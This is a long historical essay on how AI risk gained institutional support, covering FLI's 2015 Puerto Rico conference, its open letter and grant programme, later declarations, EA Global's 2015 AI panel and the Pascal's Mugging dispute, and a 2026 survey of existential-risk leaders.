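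The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is short and mild. It notes "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily" and recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Its strongest sentence is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter never mentions extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, which helps explain why Yann LeCun signed it. He was then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later became one of the best-known critics of warnings about extinction.

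An attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), gave examples of research in economics, law and computer science, and divided the technical work into four areas. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validity concerns whether a system that meets its specification might still do things nobody wants. Security means protecting a system against attackers, and control means that people can still correct a system after something has gone wrong. All four apply to ordinary software, and the document also applied them to much more capable future systems.

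The AAAI's AI Magazine printed the letter that December as Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The citation lists ten authors, none from MIRI or Bostrom's institute, though three of them, Hassabis, Legg and George, had spoken at the Summit. The editor's note reported nearly 7,000 signatures, and FLI's website now shows 11,251.

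On 15 January, ten days after the conference ended, Musk committed $10 million to a research programme that FLI would run. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. CSER (2015) described a plan to spend most of it on technical AI research and the rest on fields such as economics, law and policy.

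The meeting excluded journalists, but its results received wide press coverage. FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) listed coverage of the letter by the BBC, the Financial Times, WIRED and many others. Some coverage did not match the letter's tone, such as *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015), from the California technology site socalTECH.

FLI opened grant applications on 22 January and announced the results on 1 July. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won. The winners were to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project over up to three years. FLI kept the remaining $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising.

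The projects show how wide a subject "beneficial AI" had become:

- Three teams, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, would develop ways for an AI to learn what people prefer by watching what they do. This avoids having to write human values down in advance, at the price of having to infer them from behaviour that is often mistaken or inconsistent.
- Dietterich would study how a learning system can recognise a situation that its designers did not foresee, which he called the problem of "unknown unknowns". Such a system could then act cautiously.
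- Benya Fallenstein of MIRI would work on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. This was the closest of the announced projects to the workshops in Berkeley.
- Heather Roff would study how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* gives the sum as $136,000.

The largest published award was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. It went to the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

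FLI describes the programme as peer-reviewed, and it did fund people outside its circle, such as Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, who planned to make AI systems explain their decisions. But four of the six individual recipients named in Kumar's announcement (Dietterich, Fallenstein, Roff and Rossi) had been in Puerto Rico. Rossi was also on FLI's scientific advisory board, and Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER. Such ties would have been hard to avoid altogether in a field this small, but they make the grants weaker evidence that outsiders had taken up the subject.

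In December 2015, the machine learning community's leading conference, NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS), held a symposium in Montreal on AI's effects on society, called "Algorithms Among Us". Shanahan, Michael Osborne of Oxford and Adrian Weller of Cambridge organised it, and all three had been in Puerto Rico. Its title, like FLI's programme, covered much more than AI risk.

### Did the conference make AI risk respectable?

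Supporters of the conference often say that AI risk became a respectable subject that weekend. The best testimony for this view comes from Holden Karnofsky, who ran the Open Philanthropy Project and had been a prominent sceptic. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that he came across the idea of AI risk in 2007 and was put off mainly because hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried. He guessed that the experts had good reasons for their lack of concern and were not bothering to reply. One possible reason was the distinction between a tool, which only gives people information, and an agent, which acts on its own.

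Karnofsky then got to know AI researchers better, saw how people received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from the Puerto Rico conference, which Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy had attended. These reports and other developments changed his mind. This mattered because Open Philanthropy became a major funder of work on AI risk.

Karnofsky came to believe that no field had the relevant expertise, which is different from finding that the experts were worried. AI researchers knew how to build systems, but their training didn't require them to think about what a far more capable system might do. Karnofsky saw the conference as evidence that no hidden refutation existed. It was only one item on a list that also included a book published the year before.

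Musk's stated reason is weaker evidence. In October 2014, as socalTECH recalled, he had compared AI to "summoning the demon" and suggested it might be humanity's biggest threat. By 11 January, four days before the gift, CSER was calling him one of its advisers. He had also spoken in the session on the intelligence explosion. So the researchers' letter cannot have persuaded him that the danger was real. It may still have persuaded him that there was a field to fund, with people who would know how to spend $10 million, which is roughly Kumar's account.

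Academics were already discussing the subject before 2015. The letter credits a panel on long-term AI futures that the AAAI's president, Horvitz, set up in 2008 with Selman as co-chair. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and most of its members doubted both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. In December 2012, the month MIRI sold the Summit, the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on the impacts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. IJCAI held a panel on AI's long-term future in 2013, and Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book in 2014.

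AI risk had reached academic forums before the Puerto Rico conference, but the conference helped it gain support and funding there. The profession's 2009 panel had considered the question and come away mostly reassured. Six years later, the panel's two chairs and the sitting presidents of the AAAI and IJCAI signed a letter recommending a research programme, and within six months that programme had money and 37 teams. A young researcher who wanted to work on making AI safe could now cite the letter and apply for a grant.

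The letter made it respectable to research how to make AI do what people want, and it left open how bad the consequences might be if that research failed. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) was similarly careful in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Writing as CSER's executive director a month after the conference, he reassured readers that human-level AI was at least decades away according to most experts, and perhaps centuries. He also wrote that the public needed to be represented in the discussions, although the public had not known the conference was happening.

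### From Asilomar to New Orleans

FLI repeated the format at Asilomar from 3 to 8 January 2017, with more than 100 participants. They produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which this time included the largest dangers. One principle calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Endorsers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis, Musk and Ray Kurzweil. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*, California's legislature backed the principles in August 2018. FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a conference called Beneficial AGI, naming the event after the more ambitious kind of AI four years after the organisers had put "science or fiction?" in a session title.

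By 2025 researchers no longer depended on FLI for places to meet. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell leads, held its first conference in Paris that February. In April the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) brought together scientists from several countries to agree on priorities for safety research, much the same task as in Puerto Rico. SCAI's *Max TEGMARK* (2025) lists FLI's president among the participants. FAR.AI's San Diego workshop that December drew about four times as many people as the 2015 booklet profiled.

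FLI meanwhile used the closed conference format to bring together political, religious and community leaders. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), an article in The Verge, reports that about 90 of them met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans and did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. The article places the meeting in early January, but the meeting's own website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), dates it to 26 to 28 January 2026. The biographies on the website include staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. They also include Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Katja Grace, who had attended the 2015 Puerto Rico conference.

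The Chatham House Rule applied again, but this time FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of FLI told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because companies' size and funding tended to make their view dominant in any room. Anthony Aguirre, who had helped organise the 2015 conference, explained that former colleagues now ran large companies racing one another to AGI.

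The resulting declaration has 33 principles and is much blunter than the 2015 letter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It also rejects legal personhood for AI and would make executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm. At least 94% of those present approved each principle.

FLI published the declaration on 4 March and aimed it at voters. It was already running advertisements under the slogan "Protect What's Human" in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security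 adviser. FLI excluded the AI industry from the meeting, but the signatories include at least one industry executive, Mustafa Suleyman, who was on the Puerto Rico organising committee as a founder of DeepMind and now runs AI at Microsoft.

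## Effective Altruism Global and the dispute over AI risk as a cause

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They compare causes as well as charities, asking which malaria charity is best and whether malaria should take priority over factory farming or pandemics.

The movement's main conference series, Effective Altruism Global (EA Global), takes applications from people who share that aim, whatever their profession. AI risk is one cause among several on the programme. Much of the work is recruitment, career advice and one-to-one meetings, so a conference is successful if people leave it considering a new job or a new place to donate.

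### From Leverage Research to Google

Effective Altruism Global grew out of the Effective Altruism Summit, a week-long meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013, the year after MIRI sold the Singularity Summit. Leverage Research, a research group, organised and hosted the meeting, according to an attendee's account, *Four focus areas of effective altruism*. Eight organisations introduced themselves on the first day, according to The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit Day 1*. MIRI was the only one founded to work on AI, and most of the others dealt with poverty, animals, careers or giving. The keynote speakers were the philosopher Peter Singer, Holden Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel. Tallinn and Thiel had both been part of the Singularity Summit.

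Leverage ran a second meeting in August 2014, with a weekend conference and a smaller retreat. *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), the announcement for LessWrong readers, said existential risk reduction was part of the movement "more than ever".

In 2015 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, turned the meetings into EA Global, with some help from Leverage. The largest of that summer's three events was at Google in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August, and the others were in Oxford and Melbourne. Muehlhauser (2015), in *June 2015 Newsletter*, told MIRI's supporters that Elon Musk would be EA Global's keynote speaker and that they should apply by 10 June. A year later EA Global drew over 1,000 people to Berkeley, according to the Future of Life Institute's *August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016). That attendance was about the same as the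 higher of MIRI's two figures for the Singularity Summit.

### The panel of August 2015

The best-known session at Google was a panel on 1 August about effective altruism, "astronomical stakes" and AI, moderated by Daniel Dewey. All four speakers had taken part in earlier meetings on AI risk: Nick Bostrom in the Singularity Summit, Nate Soares in MIRI's workshops, and Stuart Russell and Musk in the Puerto Rico conference. Soares had just become the head of MIRI.

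Russell said that AI research should aim to build systems that benefit humanity. Musk said that AI was going to happen and that people should prepare for it. Four weeks later, Soares's institute, MIRI, argued in *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) that catastrophe is likely if AI research continues on its current course, and much less likely if the field works on alignment as well as on making systems more capable.

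Bostrom's contribution caused the most confusion. He rated people's probability of making a difference to AI risk as "low" rather than "medium" or "high", and some listeners thought he meant that an AI catastrophe was improbable. He later told MIRI that he had meant the chance that any one audience member would save the world, and he compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

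On stage this looked much like the Singularity Summit, with a famous entrepreneur, a well-known philosopher, a large audience and reporters. But AI risk, which had been marginal at the last Summit, was the main attraction here. This was also a movement conference, and its audience had come partly to be recruited. In *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI*, the moderator had invited questions in advance, and many were practical ones from people deciding what to do next. They asked which careers would suit someone without a gift for mathematics, whether the field was shorter of money or of researchers, and whether the many universities that use Russell's textbook could teach a course on AI safety. One person asked why there was so little discussion of regulating, delaying or stopping AI.

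### Matthews's criticism

One of the reporters was Dylan Matthews of Vox, who had written a good deal about the movement, much of it friendly. He thought of effective altruists as people who paid for malaria nets and campaigned for cage-free hens, and he found that most of his conversations at Google were about AI. Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) made three main claims:

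1. AI risk was taking a larger and larger place in a movement that had begun mostly with global poverty. Several attendees told Matthews that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.
2. The case for giving AI risk that place relied on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous benefits.
3. The movement was "very white, very male", and full of technology workers. Computer scientists had persuaded one another that the best way to save the world was to do computer science.

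Matthews concluded that the movement's priorities reflected the interests of its members more than the needs of the people they meant to help.

CEA replied mildly to the first claim. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague wrote that people focused on AI were a minority, and that poverty was not a rounding error even for someone who cares mostly about the long term, since healthier and better-educated people make later generations richer and more peaceful. They added that the speaker just before the panel was Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money to causes such as education and renewable energy. All this is compatible with what Matthews wrote, because he was complaining about how the movement was changing, and he was right about that.

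### Are the probabilities tiny?

The second claim starts from Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² human lives of a hundred years each, if people settle other solar systems and learn to run minds on computers. If $1,000 given to MIRI lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves an expected 10³⁵ lives, more than any malaria charity could. But if it lowers the probability by only 10⁻⁶⁵, it saves an expected ten-trillionth of a life. Matthews objected that the argument depends on knowing which of these figures is closer to the truth, which nobody can tell.

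He added an example, reproduced in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021). A wizard announces that humanity is about to go extinct and asks for $10 to cast a spell that will prevent it. The wizard is almost certainly lying, but if enough future lives are at stake, paying still has the higher expected value. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky originally posed it as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice.

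The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) says that the AI risk movement neither depends on this argument nor uses it often. It also disputes Matthews's smaller number, which Alexander counts as 10⁻⁶⁶, by comparing it with the odds of an unlikely story. In the story, a researcher is about to switch on a hostile superintelligence when, in the same second, a tornado carries the researcher off, a meteorite strikes, and a terrorist bomb explodes. The 2016 election has also ended in an exact tie between Trump and Sanders, and the researcher has just won the lottery for the second time running. Alexander multiplies rough odds for each event and gets 10⁻⁶⁵, which makes the whole story ten times more likely than a donation's success would be at 10⁻⁶⁶. Alexander argues that made-up numbers are still useful, so long as people check that they are remotely believable.

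That rules out 10⁻⁶⁶, but it does much less to justify the donation, since it leaves a huge range of plausible figures and assumes the money would help rather than hurt. If the figure is 10⁻¹⁷, giving to MIRI looks like an excellent choice for the same reason that paying the wizard does.

MIRI had a better answer, which was to reject multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes. It considered catastrophe highly probable if nobody acted, and said it would turn to other projects if it came to think the danger very unlikely. It told effective altruists not to donate "just in case". Yudkowsky had argued similarly in 2013 that if one danger has only a tiny chance of deciding the world's fate, some more likely danger of equal size should get the attention.

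Much of the dispute comes from confusing three probabilities: that AI causes a catastrophe, that a whole research field could prevent it, and that one donor or researcher makes the difference. MIRI thought the first was high and the second high enough to justify trying. Only the third is very small, but it is small for most large causes, and few people would call volunteering for a political campaign a Pascal's mugging. Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI risk* (2015) quotes an estimate by Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference, that a campaign volunteer has between one chance in 100,000 and one in 10 million of swinging a US presidential election.

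Carey also questioned how Matthews got from doubt to such small numbers. Matthews was unsure whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people, and whether AI might remain a mere tool. Carey argued that this kind of uncertainty should put an estimate nearer 50% than 10⁻⁵⁰. The case also doesn't require future people to count as much as living ones. If each of the next dozen generations matters a tenth as much as the present one, together they outweigh it.

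The second claim was fair to several people Matthews met, who did tell him that a minute chance was enough, but unfair to the organisation they wanted to fund. Carey conceded that it was "a bit awkward" if people were still using the argument. The remaining dispute was an ordinary one about how likely an AI catastrophe was, and neither Matthews's article nor Alexander's tornado example did much to resolve it.

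### The attendees, and a prediction that aged better

CEA partly accepted the third claim. It had a full-time staff member working on inclusivity and admitted there was "some truth" in the charge that the movement congratulated itself too much. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) still described the movement's early figures as linked by social, economic and professional class, and by a technocratic outlook.

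But a narrow membership doesn't make a group's conclusions false. Carey complained that computer scientists who worried about AI were accused of serving themselves, while everyone else who worried was accused of knowing nothing about computers. Alexander pointed out that the same objection would apply to animal welfare, which Matthews cared about and which many outsiders also consider an odd priority. The attendees' backgrounds are a good reason to seek outside checks on their reasoning, but they can't replace those checks.

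Matthews also worried that the obvious way to work on AI risk was to do more AI research, which might bring the danger closer. This worry got less attention. Carey answered that people could also lobby politicians or study strategy, and that researchers could advance safety faster than raw capability. His example was Russell, who wanted more work on systems that learn what people want and less on fine-tuning deep neural networks. The industry did the opposite. Matthews talked at Google to Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, now one of the companies building the most capable AI. Some people sympathetic to AI safety now think that its early advocates may have made the race between companies start sooner and move faster. Nobody has settled that question, but it is the part of the 2015 criticism that a critic would most want to revive.

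Matthews has since given up most of the rest of his criticism. In 2022 he described the movement as having become stranger and far more powerful, in a passage quoted in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*. In 2026 he wrote that he had plainly been wrong to dismiss the people he met at Google. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be reacting, and he now thinks those institutions were bad at seeing it coming. By then he worked for Open Philanthropy, which had been renamed, and so had a stake in the question. His retraction is about how important AI would become. Its readers argued at length about whether the movement's work has made AI any safer, which is a separate question.

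### EA Global after 2015

EA Global was at first as open to the press as the Singularity Summit had been, and its 2015 conference was on the record for journalists. Matthews says the organisers changed that rule for all later events because of his article.

People working on AI continued to attend EA Global. In *Two different events, two different perspectives on artificial intelligence risks*, a visitor to a later EA Global notes that few people in the world worked directly on AI or its implications, but that they were "heavily represented" there. The following Tuesday, the visitor wore jeans to a US Chamber of Commerce event on AI and government and felt completely underdressed.

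Ten years after the panel, the movement's leaders had nearly the opposite worry from Matthews's. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, based on a memo for a meeting of leaders of the movement's organisations, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that some people now saw effective altruism as a "legacy movement". AI safety had become a field with its own institutions, and its campus groups were often displacing effective altruist ones. Some in the movement wanted to return to global health and animal welfare. MacAskill argued instead for more work on how AI will affect society, including neglected subjects such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power among a few people.

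The older kind of recruitment continues. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an introductory meeting where the club's president explained effective altruism to newcomers, one of whom wanted to become a lobbyist.

### Meetings of AI safety leaders

CEA also runs the Summit on Existential Security, a much smaller, invitation-only event for leaders in the field of existential risk. The 2026 meeting is unusually easy to study because the organisers surveyed the guests in February, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers.

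Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, far higher than 10⁻¹⁷, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median guest gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Guests broadly agreed that the field lacked talent more than money, a question that had been posted for the 2015 panel.

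The clearest result was that 43 of the 59 guests wanted more spending to address the danger that a person or group uses AI to seize power. Carey had raised this possibility in 2015, when he replied that even an AI that remained a tool could let one human dominate all the others. The guests leaned very slightly towards spending less on the older concern that AI itself takes over, although those who expected advanced AI soonest wanted to spend more. Technical safety research came tenth of fourteen fields in a vote on where to direct significantly more resources, well behind advocacy and policy.

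One critic objected that the survey's respondents were repeating the views of a particular circle. The organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with that circle, and had given them memos by its central figures before polling them. Several of the memos promoted the danger of a human takeover. The results were presented as the views of "leaders and key thinkers", although the critic guessed that the circle accounted for perhaps 30% of serious thought on the subject.

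An organiser granted that the guests were selected for concern about existential risk, as one would expect at a meeting on that subject, and that the memos may have influenced some answers. But the organisers soon began ranking memos by the guests' votes, and many guests had probably filled in the survey before reading any. Another commenter pointed out that the first part of this reply doesn't answer the objection, because MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and many academic researchers also worry about extinction but disagree with the circle in question about what to do. The commenter suggested that a better test was whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics from each of these camps, and expected the meeting to get a middling score.

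Selection certainly affects the dates, since people who expect powerful AI in the next century seldom make a career of preparing for it now. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues, the middle half of the estimates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The corresponding range for the guests in 2026 was 2031 to 2036. The definitions differ, and AI advanced so quickly between the two surveys that the earlier one may be out of date, but selection must still account for some of the gap.
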